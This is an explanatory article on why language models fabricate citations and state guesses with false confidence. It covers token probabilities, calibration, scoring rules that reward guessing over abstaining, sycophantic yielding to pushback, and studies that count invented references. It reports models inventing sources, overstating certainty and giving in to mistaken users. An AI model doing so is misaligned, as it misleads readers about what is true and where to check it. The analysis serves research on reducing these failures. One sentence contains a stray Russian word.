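# Fabricated citations and false confidence in language models under pressure and in long contexts

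## What fabricated citations and false confidence are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although neither its input nor any real source supports it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. The answers were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and no chatbot answered "I don't know".

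Fabricated citations and false confidence are particularly harmful because they mislead readers about where to check a claim and whether it needs checking. A model can invent the reference that a reader would use to check the claim. It can also state a guess as firmly as a fact, which gives the reader less reason to check.

### How a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, multiply one probability per token to get the probability of a whole answer. For an answer made of the tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$, written in reply to an input *x*,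 that gives:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x) \times P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the input and all the tokens already written. The product doesn't include a check against a library catalogue. A model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes any other sentence, predicting a surname, a plausible co-author and a year, each from the text before it. If the first surname is wrong, the model predicts the rest of the reference from that error.

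Training sets these probabilities. In pretraining, the longest stage, a model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that this text is not labeled as true or false. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Parametric knowledge is what the model can then recall without looking anything up. It is named after the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that store this knowledge.

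The context is all the text available to a model when it generates its next token. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, distinct from the training data. The context holds the user's question, any documents the user has pasted in, the earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own replies, and the reply in progress. Several of Anthropic's Claude models accept up to a million tokens, enough for several novels.

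Recalling and reading are therefore different operations, and they fail differently. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark built on documents that change over the years, separates them by testing each model under three conditions: with the question alone, with the documents that contain the answer, and with ten search results. A wrong answer to the question alone is a failure of parametric knowledge. A wrong answer with the right document provided looks more like misreading. With search results, the model may also answer wrongly because the search (researchers call this step retrieval) fetched the wrong text.

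Models can still rely on what they learned in training when given a document. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reviews experiments in which models often ignored supplied text that conflicted with their training. Altered documents influenced the models more on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly, which is nearly the opposite of what a user would want.

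Something similar seems to happen with references. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the titles and author names of 931 real papers and asked for each paper's full bibliographic record. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. Rao and Callison-Burch interpret this gap as a sign that the models rely heavily on knowledge from training even when they can search. That is probably part of the explanation, but a follow-up check suggests that search также matters. GPT-5 was also less accurate on AI papers from 2026 than on those from 2025, although its training knowledge predates both years, and they attribute that difference to search engines not having indexed the newest papers.

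### Three ways a reference can fail

In an invented example, a user asks about medication errors, and a model replies that pharmacists make twice as many dispensing errors after three night shifts in a row. It cites a 2019 article by Orvanger and Tsele, "Consecutive Night Shifts and Dispensing Accuracy", in the *Journal of Nocturnal Pharmacy*. The authors, article and journal do not exist.

If nobody ever wrote the article in the example, the reference is a fabricated citation, and the way to catch it is to search for the work. *RefVerifier*, a tool for peer reviewers by Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), looks up each reference in three scholarly databases. A failed search is strong evidence but not proof, since databases have gaps, and the tool has a separate label for works it cannot validate, such as unpublished manuscripts. A fabricated reference can look ordinary. *CiteCheck* (2026)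 produced test cases with a prompt for a title that blends the vocabulary of two neighbouring subfields and includes a made-up method or dataset name. The results are meant to pass at a glance, and references of this kind have already got into hundreds of published conference papers.

Now suppose the article does exist, but it came out in 2016 and Tsele wrote it with somebody else. This is a corrupted citation. A title search alone would wave it through, so the check has to compare the reference with the true record field by field. *CiteAudit* (2026) lists the usual faults: the wrong journal or conference, a year that is off by more than the normal gap between a preprint and the final version, and an identifier that is invalid or belongs to another work. (The commonest identifier is the DOI, a permanent code for a publication.)

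In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, the three models got 83.6% of individual fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. Each entry had about eight scored fields, so if errors were independent, fewer than a quarter of entries would be entirely correct. The errors must therefore cluster. Rao and Callison-Burch found one such cluster in entries where the author, title and venue are all wrong, as if the model had described a different paper.

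The boundary between fabricated and corrupted references is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) compares each reference with the best candidate record in a database. It assigns a "major error" if the title similarity is below 0.90, the author similarity is below 0.50, the years differ by more than one, or the identifiers conflict. But the candidate may be the wrong paper, so a "major error" does not show that the reference is based on a real work. *CiteAudit* treats errors in two or more fields as "the most severe form of citation fabrication", so the two studies can classify the same bad reference differently.

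Finally, suppose every detail is correct, but Orvanger and Tsele only asked pharmacists how tired they felt and never counted errors. The reference is now an unsupported citation, though it passes every catalogue check. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) calls this a content-grounding failure and gives a real case. A model cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with the right bibliographic details, but claimed that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper actually requires answers that do not change over time.

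Catching that requires obtaining the source and reading it, and both steps are hard. Mocan and colleagues could retrieve the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references, and the rate ranged from 86% in computer science to 35% in biomedicine. When Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates extract and check just over 120 claims by hand, the work took about ten hours.

A cited source either exists or does not, but its support for a claim is a matter of degree. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) grades support in six steps, from a source on an unrelated topic, through misreported values and outright contradiction, to an accurate report. The difficult cases are near the top of that scale, where a source supports something slightly weaker than the claim. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort incorrect citations into nine categories, and one of their examples presents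 a finding about Twitter as a finding about all social media. When two annotators blindly relabelled samples of each other's examples, their agreement was 0.634 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

People make this mistake too. Liu and colleagues cite Jergas's 2015 review of the medical literature, which estimated that 25.4% of quotations from other papers contained an error. The rate of unsupported citations in machine-written text is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison.

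### What "confidence" can mean

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states 90% confidence in each answer. If 90 answers are right, the model is well calibrated. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. False confidence means stating answers more firmly than the chance of being right warrants. If the overconfident model had stated 60% confidence in the same answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated without being any more accurate.

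Calibration is thus separate from accuracy, and it is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is just right or wrong. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without its confidence helping a reader pick out the wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time.

A model can also decline to answer or say that it does not know, which is abstention. Asking the user for missing information can serve the same purpose. OpenAI compares two of its small models from 2025 on SimpleQA:

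| Share of all questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

In the table, o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than the newer model but nearly three times as many wrong ones. A hallucination rate also needs a stated denominator, because the newer model was wrong on 26% of all questions but on about 54% of those it answered.

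So far, "confidence" has meant a number the model writes down. The word has two other common senses, and mixing up the three causes much confusion. One is the wording of the answer, where "it is" sounds surer than "it may be". The other is the internal probability the model assigns to its own tokens, which most users never see.

Internal probability is available as a measure for every answer, but it reflects how likely the words are, not whether they are true. After "Journal of Nocturnal", the token "Pharmacy" may be close to certain even in a reference to an article that nobody wrote. A true statement may also have a low probability in any one phrasing if there are twenty ways to phrase it.

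Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared internal probabilities, written percentages and hedged wording as signals of confidence in 23 variants of small and medium-sized open models. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, internal probabilities were the best calibrated and written percentages, for which the models favoured multiples of five, were the worst. Internal probabilities lost their advantage when the models answered in free text. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was then about 54 points for internal probabilities and 49 points for hedged wording, both very poor. People also do not read hedged wording as a single number. English-speaking annotators asked how sure a phrase sounded marked a range about 23 points wide on average.

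Some evidence suggests that a model's internal computations contain a better signal of whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its next token. It found one direction in the activations that tracked whether the answer was likely to be right and another that tracked the confidence the model would state. The two were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). If this holds widely, some false confidence is a reporting error, and reducing it wouldn't require the model to learn more facts.

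### Pressure and long context

Most tests of these failures use short, neutral questions. Real use is often neither short nor neutral.

Pressure is anything in the input that pushes a model towards an answer the evidence does not support. It can be a demand, such as a request for five peer-reviewed sources with DOIs and no caveats. It can be a false premise built into the question, as when a user asks why Orvanger and Tsele retracted an article they never retracted. It can also be pushback, when the user challenges an answer the model has already given. A model that gives in to a mistaken user shows sycophancy, the tendency to put siding with the user ahead of accuracy.

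Long context covers two situations. In one, the user supplies one or more very long documents, and the model has to find and report what they contain. In the other, a conversation runs for many turns and the context fills with the model's earlier replies, including its mistakes. Anthropic warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, and Augenstein reports that models are less faithful to long supplied texts.

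Every probability in the product formula is conditional on the input *x*, so a failure rate measured on one sort of input may not hold for other sorts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked trivia questions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and then sent a persuasive follow-up message. The average gap between the model's internal confidence and its accuracy grew from 6.4 points to 26.4. For Gemma 2 9B, a model of similar size and age, the gap grew only from 10.2 to 15.5, so the size of the effect also differs between models.

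Stronger models show a similar contrast, though the comparison is less controlled. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. In their own test of multi-turn conversations on law, medicine, research and coding, the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated in about 30% of cases. Conversation length can't explain the whole difference, because those conversations also involved harder questions and longer answers. Newer models have since replaced both systems. A longer input can also help if it contains the right article, because the model can read what it would otherwise have to recall.

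## Why a model invents a reference instead of saying it does not know

In May 2025, four researchers asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles, dated 2005 and 2007. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from 2001.

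The test appears in the technical paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which Kalai wrote with Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang. They argue that pretraining leads models to produce false statements even when the training text contains no errors, and that developers then optimise models for tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

### What pretraining leaves behind

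OpenAI points out that base models, which have only been through pretraining, rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket unclosed. Spelling and brackets follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, whereas birthdays and the volume numbers of journal articles follow no pattern.

The theory compares writing with a task that looks easier, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Take all the plausible statements in some domain and split them into a valid set $V$ and a set of errors $E$. Any base model can act as a judge. It accepts a statement if the model gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Now test the judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half false statements picked at random. Call the share it gets wrong $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is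 it valid"). The chance that the model itself writes something false is then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures imitation error as the gap between how often the model writes statements above the $1/|E|$ threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

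The bound holds because each kind of mistake in judging has a counterpart in writing. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects a true statement, the model gives it too little probability. When $\delta$ is small, the missing probability must go to other statements at or below the $1/|E|$ threshold. True statements there can hold at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, so the rest goes to false ones.

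OpenAI's paper assumes training text without errors, and the researchers expect the many errors in real text to make matters worse. The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small, and there is good reason to expect that after pretraining. If a model wrote above-the-line statements too often or too rarely, multiplying the probabilities of all those statements by one factor would lower the training loss, so training tends to close the gap. The argument does not depend on the model predicting one word at a time.

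How often the judge fails depends on the kind of fact. For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, the paper ties the error rate to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. If 800 are about people whose birthdays appear repeatedly, such as Einstein, and 200 are about people whose birthdays appear only once, the singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

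According to an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday observations in the training data appear only once, about one in five further birthday questions from the same source would concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. For those questions, a base model that answers with a date, as the source does, will be right about once in 365 tries. The share of facts seen once is only an estimate of how much the model never saw. It does not imply that the model gets those facts wrong, though people often misread the result that way.

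The formal version, for $N$ training examples and a singleton rate $sr$, holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\min|E_c|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 1,000 examples, the square-root term exceeds 2, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound. With a billion examples and the same 20% singleton rate, that term falls to about 0.005, and the lower bound is just under 19%, minus $\delta$.

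The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. References fit this assumption only in part. Page numbers fit it well, but a topic narrows down the likely authors and journals.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound on bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it and are simple enough to control completely. They trained each model on 10,000 film records and varied how often records repeated. As the share of facts seen once went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration, the counterpart of $\delta$, also grew, so the bound permits a rate of false records below the share of facts seen once.

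They then deliberately made some models imitate their data less faithfully by giving extra weight to a small part of the training examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40% while the singleton rate stayed the same. This is good evidence for the trade-off in the formula, though the experiment used film records, which are much simpler than a page of prose.

The theory also uses an odd definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the earlier version, a fact is whatever the source documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it correctly cited a paper that Wikipedia never mentions.

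Language models also make errors when they have all the information they need. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Better models can avoid errors of this kind, but reasoning cannot recover a page number that was never in the training text.

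### Why guessing survives later training

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about such things, but OpenAI argues that the way most tests are scored discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including an honest "I don't know." A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so any guess with some chance of being right, even a birthday picked at random, has a higher average score than abstaining.

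OpenAI's paper reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with made-up details.

The rewards used in training can also fail to encourage a model to say it does not know. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a common form of reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The model earns a reward only if its final number matches the answer key, so a refusal and a wrong number both earn zero.

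The repair is to charge for mistakes. Pick a threshold $t$, say 0.75, and let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This beats 0 when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. The product $pt$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves $p > t$. A model that wants the best score should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At $t = 0.5$ a mistake costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 paper prints the cost at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

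The rule changes which model looks better. Applying the penalties to the SimpleQA results given earlier for two of OpenAI's models produces these scores per 100 questions:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 |

Under ordinary grading, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model. With any of the penalties, it scores far lower, and both models do worse than a program that answers "I don't know" to everything and scores 0. The comparison is a little unfair because the models weren't told about any penalty.

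Examiners have long used such penalties, for instance in older versions of the American SAT. The 2025 paper adds the proposals to state the threshold in the question itself and to build it into the main benchmarks. Without a stated threshold, the size of the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher, and developers have no agreed target. OpenAI argues that a few extra hallucination tests won't help much if the most widely watched scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses.

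*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea by putting a rescaled version of the rule in the prompt, with $t$ points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rescaling doesn't change the best strategy. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four frontier models in its case study abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

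So those models moved in the right direction but not far enough. Moon's own experiments suggest that smaller models may respond to an explicit option to abstain but not to the threshold at all. The experiments tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 short trivia questions. With the threshold at 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

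Models almost entirely ignored the threshold even when Moon supplied their chance of success in the prompt, so that they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, they averaged 0.037. An inability to estimate their own chances therefore does not explain this result.

The arithmetic behind the incentive argument is therefore sound, but it doesn't establish how much of a given model's guessing comes from benchmarks. Stating a penalty in a prompt doesn't undo habits from training, so training with penalties for wrong answers is a more direct test of the argument.

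### Half-remembered references

A reference contains several facts, and a model may have seen some of them far more often than others. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1, working without search, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics. Niimi checked all 100 records by hand against Google Scholar and found that 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

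Generated records of real papers tended to be more accurate when the paper was highly cited. The similarity between the generated record and the true one correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. Niimi uses citation count as a proxy for how often the paper appeared in the training data, which seems reasonable but is not a measurement of it.

Niimi also estimates that invention starts to give way to recall once a paper has around 90 citations, and that recall becomes nearly word for word at around 1,200. The second figure is somewhat doubtful because it is the citation count of a single paper, the least-cited one in the cluster of near-perfect records. Niimi's own examples of errors also include papers well above it, with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations.

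Among the 68 corrupted records, titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. This is roughly what one would expect, because a blog post or lecture mentions a title and a lead author, while page numbers hardly ever appear outside reference lists.

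The year showed no relation to citation count. Niimi interprets this to mean that the model infers a plausible year from when the topic was active. The model may instead have copied the year from the template in the prompt, which had 2023 in the year field. The prompt also asked for "recent" papers, and all four of the erroneous records that Niimi analyses in detail carry the year 2023.

One of Niimi's examples shows how a model turns a half-remembered title into a false one. When asked about a marketing technique called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 cited a paper named "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". No such paper exists, but the first four words of the title match those of a real 2005 paper, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis".

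At the fifth word, the model could continue the title with "Iso-value" or "Customer Data." "Iso-value" is rare, and a model can produce it only from a memory of this particular paper, while "Customer Data" would fit hundreds of marketing titles. If the specific memory is faint, the generic phrase has the higher probability, and the rest of the title then follows from it. No step marks the change from recalling a title to composing one. The other details of the reference were a similar mixture, with surnames that match a 2007 marketing study and a journal that exists.

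A model can invent a reference even when it remembers a lot about the subject, because its memories of very famous papers can overlap. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 invented a paper called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", listed nearly the same authors, and placed it in the journal of the 2020 article.

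The study covers one model, one discipline and 100 records, so the exact percentages may not generalize. The prompt also asked for five papers per topic and forbade any explanation. GPT-4.1 could leave a field blank when unsure, but it had no natural way to indicate that it could recall only three suitable papers. The demand for five papers may have contributed as much as poor memory to some of the 17 fabricated citations. Partial memory would still help explain why models guess more about obscure works than about invented ones, since they would have some memory of an obscure work on which to base a guess.

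### Signals inside the model

A model that invents an answer may do so despite an internal sign of trouble, or it may have no such sign. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for one in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, and others come with a text that lacks the passage needed to answer them.

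Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score for every token it could write. The researchers calculated a margin by taking the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracting the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase like "I don't know". A positive margin suggests that the model will answer, and the margin correctly predicted what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about whether a question could be answered, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

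To find where the margin comes from, they attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's components. The components are the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the larger processing blocks between them. They tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure first to open every gate and then to close them all. Most gates opened and closed with the pressure. The components whose gates did not make up what the paper calls the commit-abstain circuit, a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Components that favour answering tend to sit in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the margin.

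Nguyen and colleagues tested this account by amplifying each group of components, which mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. When they amplified the abstaining components up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effect.

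Removing components gave results that were less consistent with the theory. Without the abstaining components, 17.1% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and 7.8% flipped the other way, as the theory predicts. Removing the answering components also led to more answering, when one would expect more abstention: 31.7% of decisions flipped towards answering and only 3.4% towards abstaining. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The answering components therefore seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, and describing them as a simple push to answer is misleading.

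The most practical result comes from a small add-on network that reads the circuit's activity and decides whether the model should answer. It made the right choice 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% when the model's own margin was used to decide. A similar network that read the same number of components outside the circuit was right only about 69% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that the circuit contains usable information that the model does not use when deciding whether to answer.

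How far this explains invented references is less certain. The experiments concern questions that nobody could answer from the available material, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. A request for papers on RFM analysis is answerable because such papers exist, but the model recalls them poorly, and a circuit that detects missing passages may not detect poor recall. The models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, although the add-on network improved decisions in two larger models too (27 and 35 billion parameters).

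### Whether a model has to hallucinate

A system can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, although some writers have concluded from results like the pretraining bound that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang make this point themselves, under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

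The $\delta$ term makes the bound consistent with such a system. Suppose the training text answers 90% of birthday questions correctly and replies "I don't know" to the other 10%. A system that always says "I don't know" never writes those correct dates, so $\delta$ is 0.9. As a judge, it rejects every correct date, which together make up 45% of the test mixture. Twice 0.45 minus 0.9 is zero, so the lower bound on the system's error rate is zero.

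The theorem rules out a model that imitates its training text faithfully, has gaps in its knowledge and still makes no errors. Researchers call this faithful imitation calibration, but they also use the word for how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure departs from its training text, but its stated confidence can still match its accuracy perfectly, so a model can hallucinate rarely and report its confidence accurately.

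A chatbot that answered only from a fixed database could avoid inventing references, but it would be of little use for most of what people ask. OpenAI's paper cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones.

Invented references should be easier to prevent than most other errors, because a system can consult existing catalogues of real publications. But a model that can search still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing and the grader gives no credit for saying so, because an invented answer has a better expected score.

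## Counting citations that do not exist

A program can count invented references by looking up each reference in the same catalogues that could prevent them, whereas checking most other false statements requires finding and weighing evidence. Researchers have run such programs on hundreds of thousands of references written by models and on more than a hundred million in academic papers. When researchers asked models for references, between about a tenth and nearly all of them failed the check, depending on the model. In academic papers, the share is usually well below 1%.

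### How the check works

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical check of a paper's reference list, which is usually in a PDF file. A program called GROBID splits the list into references and each reference into authors, title, venue and year. The software then searches for the title in DBLP, a catalogue of computer-science publications, and in Google Scholar. If neither returns a close match, it searches the open web. If that fails too, a language model rereads the original text of the reference, in case GROBID misidentified the title, and the software searches again. A reference that still has no match counts as invalid.

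A "close" match needs a definition. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance $d$, the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1 by dividing by the length of the longer title:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

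Both teams flag a reference if no title in the databases reaches a similarity of 0.9, so a long title can contain one or two wrong words and still pass.

In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the rule flags a reference to a real paper. Sixteen conference papers cite "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", but the real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Ignoring capitals, it takes 33 edits to turn one title into the other, and the longer title has 78 characters, so the similarity is about 0.58, which is low enough to be flagged. The wrong title probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, so the error may not have involved a language model.

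The opposite mistake is also possible, because Xu and colleagues' check compares only titles and so passes a reference with a real title and the wrong authors. Title checks therefore give only an approximate count of fabricated citations. They include corrupted citations only when the title is badly garbled, and they don't test whether a source supports the claim.

Asking a language model whether a reference is real cannot replace checking databases. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and the models judged 38% correctly on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

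### False alarms and misses

Xu and colleagues ran the same software on references written by models and on references in published papers. In a random sample of 400 model-written references that the software had flagged as invalid, 392 were invalid. In 56,381 papers from eight conferences on machine learning and computer security, it flagged 2,530 references, which sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking by hand. Of these, 1,301 pointed to real publications and 490 to websites, software and other non-academic sources. Only the remaining 739, or 29%, were invalid.

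The software read published papers almost as accurately. It raised 1,791 false alarms on about 2.2 million references, fewer than one in a thousand. But only about one reference in 3,000 was invalid, so the false alarms outnumbered the invalid references. The same rate of false alarms would hardly matter for the model-written references, about half of which were invalid. When such a tool is run on an ordinary bibliography, most individual flags are likely to be wrong.

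Sakai and colleagues found that papers with several flagged references were much more likely to contain a bad one than papers with a single flag. A hand check confirmed a bad reference in 5% of papers with one flag, 61% of those with four, and all ten of those with nine or more.

False alarms occur when a program misreads a PDF or mistakes the name of a journal for the title. Databases also cover some venues badly, particularly regional journals in languages other than English, and an author may have translated the title. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, add that unusual reference styles and missing DOIs confuse the tools. They worked with the company Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65, at least one reference cited a work they could not find.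 In 22, the suspect references were real, and the other 13 remained unclear.

Missed fabrications are harder to count, because nobody rechecks millions of references that passed. Lenient matching rules let some through. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept a match if one title begins or ends with the other and the shorter has at least ten letters or digits. An invented title that starts with "Digital Libraries" would match a real work with that title.

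Fabricated citations also get into the databases. When a published paper cites a work that does not exist, Google Scholar may create an entry for it that later checks can find. Zhao and colleagues report that such entries have become steadily more common since 2024, so they accept such an entry only if it has at least three citations or mentions. That rule excludes most one-off fabrications, but it would accept the wrong AugMix title, which has 220 citations on Google Scholar.

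### What models write when asked for references

In the part of their study that tested models, Xu and colleagues asked 13 of them for references in 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt named a field and an example paper and required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format. It forbade explanations, as the prompt in Niimi's study did, and also apologies and empty lists. The table gives the share of each model's readable references that failed the title check.

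| Model | Failed the check |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | 71.9% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 78.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% |

Model size explains some of this range. Four of the five worst results belong to small models, and ByteDance built one of them, UI-TARS, to operate computer screens, not to recall literature. But size can't explain why GPT-5 did more than twice as badly as Claude Sonnet 4. All of Grok 4 Fast's references on artificial intelligence were invalid, and hand checks showed that, unlike the other models, it had mostly pieced them together from the example papers in the prompts.

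The failure rate depended about as much on the subject as on the model. Averaged over all 13 models, it was 28.8% for computational linguistics and 80.2% for digital libraries. Even for DeepSeek V3.1, the best model, it ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a catch-all category for other computer science. The failure rate also rose with the year in the reference, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.8% for 2025. One would expect this if the models were relying on memory, since they can have seen few papers from 2025 in training.

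Xu and colleagues also switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning in half of the runs, and the average failure rate rose from 52.7% to 54.8%. They reached the models through an intermediary service and warn that its settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools, so the result doesn't show that search is ineffective.

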